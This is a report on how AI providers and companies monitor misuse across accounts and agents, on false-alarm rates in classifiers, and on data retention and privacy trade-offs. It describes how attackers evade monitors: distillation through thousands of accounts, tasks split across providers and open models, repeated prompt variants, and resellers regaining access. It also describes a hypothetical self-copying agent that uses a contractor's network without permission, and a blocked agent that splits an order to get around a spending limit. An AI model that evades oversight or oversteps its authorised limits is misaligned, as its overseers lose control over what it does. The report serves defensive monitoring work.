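An account may carry only part of one organisation's activity or combine the activity of many people. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba distilled Claude through two main pools of fraudulent accounts, one with nearly 5,000. Some of the accounts also carried requests from other Chinese developers. Anthropic also describes an account that looked like a single user but was reselling access to more than a dozen unrelated customers.

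Activity per account can also look ordinary. Anthropic found that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had sent it almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers over ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. This is also the hardest case in Khilar's analysis, because requests written by real people may be indistinguishable from those of ordinary users. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign averaged roughly 850 exchanges per account per day, which would be easier to notice.

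Anthropic tries to trace linked accounts to an organisation so that it can act against them together. It also requires some suspicious users to verify their identity. A monitor that treated a reseller's account as one person's could wrongly combine unrelated customers' requests into a plan that none of them had.

Activity is harder to attribute when agents can copy themselves. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection and consults several other companies' models. The agents are later found to have used a defence contractor's network without permission, and it is unclear how many actors were involved. The article defines "thin" identity as tying each action to a responsible person or organisation, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity distinguishes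 the agents themselves, as lasting units with coherent goals.

*AI Identity* (2026) describes several levels at which a system can identify an agent. The choice determines which orders a monitor adds together. Suppose six running copies of a purchasing agent each place one $4,000 server order for the same team:

| What counts as one actor | Orders in the same total | Effect on the server purchase |
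|---|---|---|
| The underlying model | All orders by agents that use the model | One total, mixed with orders by unrelated agents |
| The agent as the company configured it | All orders by the purchasing agent | One total, mixed with other teams' orders |
| The running copy | One order per copy | Six totals of $4,000 |
| The team the agent acts for | All orders for the team, by any agent | One total, with the team's other orders |

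The last choice resembles the rule that banks combine cash transactions made by or on behalf of the same person. It is the hardest to apply when agents delegate work to other agents. Each agent in a chain should receive no more authority than the one before it, and a monitor at the end of the chain needs to trace the work back to the team. As of April 2026, *AI Identity* found no deployed standard for verifying delegation chains with several steps.

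Thin identity is enough to total the servers a team ordered, since the total doesn't depend on how many agents placed the orders. But to learn which agent decided to split the purchase, the company also needs to know which copy placed each order and what instructions it had received. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should sometimes penalise agents directly, because agents make many decisions that no person reviews. They propose legal entities that people own and AI systems run, with a digital certificate for every official action. They expect agents in such an entity to share control only with agents that have the same goals. That prediction is untested, but a company can keep a useful record of its own agents without accepting it.

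### One record for a company's own agents

A company can assign identities to its agents before they start work, while a provider often has to infer who is behind an account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three ways in which a company can still fail to trace an action to a responsible person. Several people may share the agent's login, the agent may serve several people without recording whose task it is doing, or the identity system may not connect the agent to an owner. If one purchasing agent serves five teams and the log doesn't record which team each order was for, nobody can use the log to total the orders by team.

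The remedy is to give each agent a lasting identifier and a named owner, and to record who requested each task. Each agent should also have its own login, because if it borrows an employee's, the log will mix the agent's orders with the employee's own.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends credentials that cover specific permissions, expire after a set time, and can't pass from one agent to another. These credentials let an outside party check which agent it is dealing with, help investigators attribute actions afterwards, and make it possible to intervene when something goes wrong. The agent's developer has to build a way to issue them, and the company that deploys the agent has to manage them, which includes rechecking the agent when its underlying model changes.

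Expiring credentials can interrupt long-term monitoring. If an agent receives a new identifier with each daily credential, its 30-day spending total could restart every day. The company can avoid this by keeping the same identifier when it replaces the credential. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a design in which the human owner issues a credential naming the agent and can revoke it before it expires.

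Revoking an agent's access is harder when several people have authorised it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that records authorisations as connections in a graph. If one team withdraws its authorisation, a shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid path remains. This prevents one team from disrupting another's work, but a company that wants to stop a misbehaving agent must remove every valid path.

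Agents also need to share limits. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking employees and agents against one record of what the organisation has authorised them to do. Before each transaction, the system reserves the amount against both the per-transaction limit and the total limit. If a company set one total limit for a team, an employee and two agents could not each spend the full amount. Kaptein and colleagues' fleet-wide risk budget needs a similar shared record.

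The record can extend to sellers if they know which agent is ordering. *Provable Authority* notes that Visa has a protocol for identifying agents to merchants, and that Google's payment protocol attaches a signed authorisation to each transaction. These protocols help a seller confirm who is buying, but a seller that receives one of six orders still needs information from the buyer or the other sellers to calculate the total.

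### Campaigns that span several providers

A provider's records cover only its own models. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a network of more than 20 dating apps that advertised its profiles as real people. Claude wrote as more than 4,700 invented people, who talked with at least 25,000 users over two weeks. Another model suggested replies for paid workers, and a third edited profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception nor how the apps made money was visible in any single exchange.

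Anthropic banned the accounts and gave the relevant details to the other AI providers and to Apple and Google, whose stores carried the apps. Guru and colleagues report that the company also regularly shares technical indicators and descriptions of attackers' methods with governments and industry partners. Indicators can include web domains, network addresses and app names. Another provider can search its own records for them and may find the same group, even if the group's requests there look harmless.

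This kind of sharing starts after one company has recognised a campaign. If every provider has only a harmless-looking part of it, none may have a reason to alert the others. Providers could compare records earlier, but they would have to exchange information about many customers who had done nothing wrong. Indicators also lose value when a group changes its accounts and servers. In one biological research case, Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that was reselling access to Claude, and the operator had access again within days. The platform also used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so neither provider had the full record.

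Openly downloadable models leave a larger gap because people can run them on their own computers, where no provider logs their use. Brown and colleagues assume that an attacker uses such a model to divide a task and combine the answers, and sends only the subtasks that need a stronger model to a commercial one. The commercial provider can still look for related requests, but it never receives the original goal or the final result. As open models improve, attackers can do more of the work on their own computers, leaving less for providers to monitor.

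A company can often link its own agents' activity even when no model provider sees all of it. Suppose one purchasing agent runs on Claude, a second on a GPT model and a third on an open model. No provider has a record of all the server orders, but all three agents spend the company's money, so the company can total the orders in its own payment system. To track leaks the same way, it would have to route every file and outgoing message through systems it controls, including those that agents handle on outside services.

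## False alarms, privacy and what to do after an alarm

A monitor that links many accounts examines a great deal of harmless activity to find a few harmful campaigns, so most of its alarms may be false even if it rarely makes a mistake. The harm from false alarms depends on how the company responds to them and who reads the records behind them.

### When almost everything is harmless

Suppose 10 of a million sessions belong to a campaign. A monitor with 80 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate flags 8 of those 10, along with about 10,000 harmless sessions. Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 830 hours to review them all.

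When people judge a test, they often overlook how rare the harmful cases are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and has two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every affected record, it would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70 percent of those records, that share would fall only to 58 percent, so recall matters much less than the false positive rate. *Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012), a set of lecture slides, quotes Axelsson's conclusion that such systems are limited mainly by how well they suppress false alarms.

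Axelsson also looked at research on operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. This research suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm system well before half of its alarms are false.

A second check can be slower and more careful, because it handles only the 1 percent of sessions that the first check flags. If it keeps all 8 real alarms, it would have to clear all but 8 of the 10,000 false ones for half of the final alarms to be real. That is a false positive rate of 0.08 percent. The flagged sessions have already looked suspicious once, so testing the second check on ordinary sessions would make it look better than it is.

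Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a real two-stage check, in which a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. A fast first stage flags 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and a second stage that reasons before answering reduces this to 0.4 percent. The second stage also raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6 to 17 percent, though that estimate comes from only 52 real cases. If a second check did equally well on the million sessions, it would leave about 7 real alarms and roughly 470 false ones, which is few enough to review, though only about one alarm in 70 would be real.

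Both of Anthropic's stages read the same material. A second check for campaigns could use new evidence by testing whether the flagged sessions belong together. Suppose a company sorts the million sessions into 100,000 groups of ten, and the whole campaign falls into one group. If false alarms are independent, only about 11 harmless groups would contain three or more flagged sessions. The campaign's group almost certainly would too, so a reviewer would have about 12 groups to examine. In practice there would be more, because a customer whose normal work looks suspicious sets off many false alarms. A campaign spread over several groups might also escape detection.

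### Counting actions, sessions and campaigns

A monitor's error rates also depend on what its developers count. Suppose a campaign consists of ten sessions of 20 actions, and two actions in each session are harmful. A monitor catches each harmful action with a probability of 10 percent and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless actions. If its errors are independent, the same monitor has these rates:

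| Counted by | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 10% | 0.1% |
| Session | 19% | 2% |
| Group of ten sessions | 88% | 18% |

The detector's developers could truthfully report that it catches 88 percent of campaigns and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of actions, but a reader might not realise that it also flags 18 percent of harmless groups as large as the campaign.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, test the stateful monitor by counting recall by campaign and false positives by conversation. This is reasonable because one blocked request can expose a campaign, and each wrongly refused conversation affects a user. But the results aren't directly comparable with those from a test that counts both by session.

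Grouping records into cases also changes the share of alarms that are real. In Axelsson's example, a detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 flags 20 records from break-ins and about 10 harmless ones. If a security officer treats the ten records from each break-in as one case, the 20 records become 2 cases, while the 10 false alarms probably come from 10 different events. The share of real alarms then falls from two thirds to one sixth.

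### How carefully people review

Many companies rely on a person to approve an agent's risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts they see. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of them. Testers stopped about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

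The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts with its classifier. Even so, the decline over a session is what one would expect if people tire of approving harmless requests. In a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions, people avoid the requests altogether by starting in a mode that skips permission prompts.

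There is much less evidence on how well people review alarms about groups of actions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. This hints that people examine plans more closely, though they may reject a plan for many reasons besides safety. A manager might likewise pay more attention to one request for $24,000 of servers, with the team's original message attached, than to five separate requests to release a $4,000 order.

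### Matching the response to the evidence

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma that follows from the base-rate problem. If intruders are rare, responding to every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on the cost of the response. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that a response would prevent, and C the cost of responding to a harmless case. Responding is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, or:

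p > C / (C + H)

Suppose an unapproved server purchase would cost the company $2,400 in return fees. If a hold costs $24 of a manager's time, it is worthwhile when more than 1 percent of alarms are real. If suspending the agent for a day costs $3,600, at least 60 percent of alarms must be real to justify it. For an email that might leak data and cause $240,000 of damage, a $24 hold is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 10,000 is real. The formula leaves out fatigue, which may make the manager less careful after each unnecessary hold.

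A company has several options between ignoring an alarm and shutting the agent down:

| Response | Evidence needed | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Log the action | None | The company can cheaply undo any harm later |
| Ask the agent or user for the purpose | Signs that actions may be related | Innocent explanations are common and easy to check |
| Slow the agent down | An unusual pattern, but no specific forbidden outcome | Harm grows with the number of actions |
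| Require sign-off for the next action | A total over a limit, or a probable link | The next action would be costly to undo |
| Block the action | A clear breach, or weaker evidence if the harm would be severe | The action would complete harm that nobody can undo |
| Investigate past actions | A confirmed breach or several linked alarms | Earlier harm may be continuing |
| Undo past actions | Confirmation that the outcome was forbidden | Undoing them costs less than leaving them in place |

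Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these. The agent's edits to files in the user's project skip the classifier because the user can review them through version control. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and prompts the user. This count is a simple aggregate monitor. With a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, a harmless session would need about 5,000 checked actions on average to reach 20 blocks.

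When a limit applies to single actions, telling a blocked agent to try another approach can lead it to split the action into smaller ones. If a check blocks an $8,000 order, the agent may get two $4,000 orders through instead. Auto mode tells the agent not to work around a block, but a purchasing system should also count the blocked request when it evaluates later orders for the same need.

Asking an agent for its purpose is easy, but the answer may be wrong or misleading. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input so that they can't lead the classifier to approve something dangerous. A purchasing monitor that asks why the agent placed several orders should therefore check the answer before accepting it.

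A classifier can also misread an approval. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. This is another reason for an approval to state the amount and the need it covers.

Suppose the purchasing monitor links the server orders only after the third, when the agent has spent $12,000. It should hold the fourth order immediately because the total is above $5,000. A manager can then read the team's request. If the team asked for all six servers on the first day, the manager can approve the full $24,000 or decide which orders to cancel, starting with any that haven't shipped. If the requests arrived separately for unrelated needs, the manager can release the fourth order and correct the grouping.

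The company needs more evidence before it searches the agent's older orders for other split purchases. A note showing that the agent planned to stay under the limit would be enough. The company could require sign-off for all the agent's orders during the search. Suspending the agent before anyone reads the request would repeat the IRS's mistake of seizing accounts before interviewing their owners.

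### Too early or too late

Under a rule about a total, nothing is forbidden until one action takes the total over the limit. If a monitor stops an agent before then, it interferes with conduct that is still permitted. If it waits for more evidence, much of the harm may already have happened. Suppose a company's agents place 1,000 first orders for a server, and 20 of these begin a split purchase:

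| The monitor holds | Orders held | Part of a split purchase | Already spent on each need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every first order | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | $0 |
| A second order within a week | 60 | 20 (33%) | $4,000 |
| A third order within a week | 25 | 19 (76%) | $8,000 |

Holding the second order is a good compromise in this example. It avoids 940 of the 1,000 holds, and the $4,000 already spent is an amount the agent may spend without approval.

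Most of the harm in a leak comes from the last action, when the data is sent. A nightly review is therefore too late, and the monitor has to check outgoing messages before they leave. A rule can do this by restricting outside email once an agent has read customer records, without restricting the reading itself.

Sometimes the monitor can't observe the last step. A user can collect harmless answers from an agent and combine them outside the monitored system, so there is no final request to block. The monitor then has to act on incomplete evidence, and it makes sense to start with responses that cause honest users little disruption, such as slowing the agent down. If an agent copies 100 files an hour and a review takes two hours, reducing the rate to 10 an hour means that it copies 20 files during the review instead of 200.

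Brown, Bhargav and colleagues measure how early a monitor raises an alarm by counting the turns an attacker takes before the monitor flags a harmful one. If the monitor misses the campaign, they count all of its turns. This rewards early detection, but a monitor that blocked every first request would get a perfect score. An evaluation therefore also has to count the harmless users a monitor stopped and the alarms it raised before anything harmful had happened, as Pramod and colleagues did.

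### Keeping records without exposing everyone

An aggregate monitor keeps and combines records, which many people object to. False alarms add to the problem, because each one may lead a stranger to read a harmless conversation. In the example of a million sessions, that could happen about 10,000 times if people reviewed every alarm.

The simplest protection is to delete records after a fixed time, but this limits how far back the monitor can look. If a provider deletes everything after 30 days, it can't connect today's request with one from five weeks ago. A company can reduce this loss by keeping the less sensitive information for longer. To total a team's server orders, for example, it needs only the amount, date and purpose of each order, so it can delete the messages earlier. Anthropic's consumer terms similarly allow it to keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the safety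 scores for up to seven.

Another option is to replace names with codes. The monitor can still add up one person's actions as long as the code stays the same. But a long record under one code can reveal who the person is. Frequently changing the codes protects people better, but the monitor has to restart its totals with each change.

A monitor could also report only on large groups. This works well for studying how people use a service, but it hides small campaigns. If every report has to cover at least 20 accounts, a campaign run from five will never appear. This is why Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum group size for safety investigations.

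A company can also withhold names until a reviewer has assessed the evidence. In the *Chatrie* investigation, Google supplied anonymous location data first and names only at the last stage. A reviewer can tell that six server orders exceed a limit without knowing which employee requested them. Withholding names suits an aggregate monitor better than the other protections because it limits what people learn while still letting the monitor link actions. It protects people less when the evidence is a conversation, since the text often identifies the writer.

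### What the providers keep

Some business customers have zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually. These systems therefore can't recognise harm that only a series of requests reveals.

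On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring businesses to let it keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In one example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards.

Many regulated businesses objected. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that will let customers store the records themselves. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presented this as the end of the retention requirement, but in November Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed retention for at least 30 days as the default. Eligible customers can use zero retention with some of these models until the new system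 is ready.

OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse of its API, the service through which businesses connect to its models, for up to 30 days by default. It has also introduced Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across interactions without showing their content to OpenAI's staff. The main arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Where the records stay | Who can review a flagged pattern |
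|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for its most capable models | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff; OpenAI sees only the type of activity and its severity |
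| OpenAI's Private Retention | Encrypted, on systems OpenAI manages | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention, for severe risks | With OpenAI, for content its classifiers flag | OpenAI's staff |

"Zero retention" also has exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company may keep a flagged session for up to two years even under a zero-retention arrangement. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that a person can review and report them. A customer that reaches a model through another company also has to check that company's terms. AWS's *Data retention* says that by default, Amazon's cloud service may keep data for safety purposes but doesn't pass it to the model's developer.

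Ordinary users have fewer choices. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that OpenAI's new system doesn't cover its free or paid consumer plans.

### Safety or surveillance

Both providers consider it necessary to link requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together the questions may suggest a planned attack. But someone defending the company's network might ask the same things, so the provider would also be compiling records on people doing ordinary security work.

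A long record reveals things about a person that no single entry does. Judges raised this objection in principle to location tracking, and it also applies to records of agent sessions. If 10 sessions in a million are harmful, the provider has to keep the other 999,990 to find those 10. Businesses also have legal reasons to object, because many operate under rules about who may see privileged legal material, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety.

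With the new systems, a provider can look for patterns without its own employees reading the records. The customer now has to provide staff to review the alarms, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A bank's reviewers know its projects and can probably clear false alarms faster than outsiders could. But if the customer itself is running the campaign, sending it the alarms mostly warns it.

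OpenAI avoids part of this problem because it receives its own limited signal and can act on it. But its staff can't read the conversation to check whether the alarm was false, so a customer who appeals may have to share the content. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption and related methods can improve both safety and privacy, but lists appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges.

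The case for linking requests is stronger than the case for any particular retention period. Hu and Wang's proof shows that some attacks can't be recognised from single actions, and the 2025 espionage campaign shows that attackers do divide their work. But neither provider reports in its announcement how many campaigns the longer records have exposed or how many harmless customers the systems have flagged. Without these figures, customers can't judge whether 30 days is better than 7 or 90.

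A company that monitors its own agents can postpone some of the intrusion into private messages. It can hold the fourth server order based on data in the order system, so a reviewer needs to open the team's messages only to find out whether the orders were for the same need.
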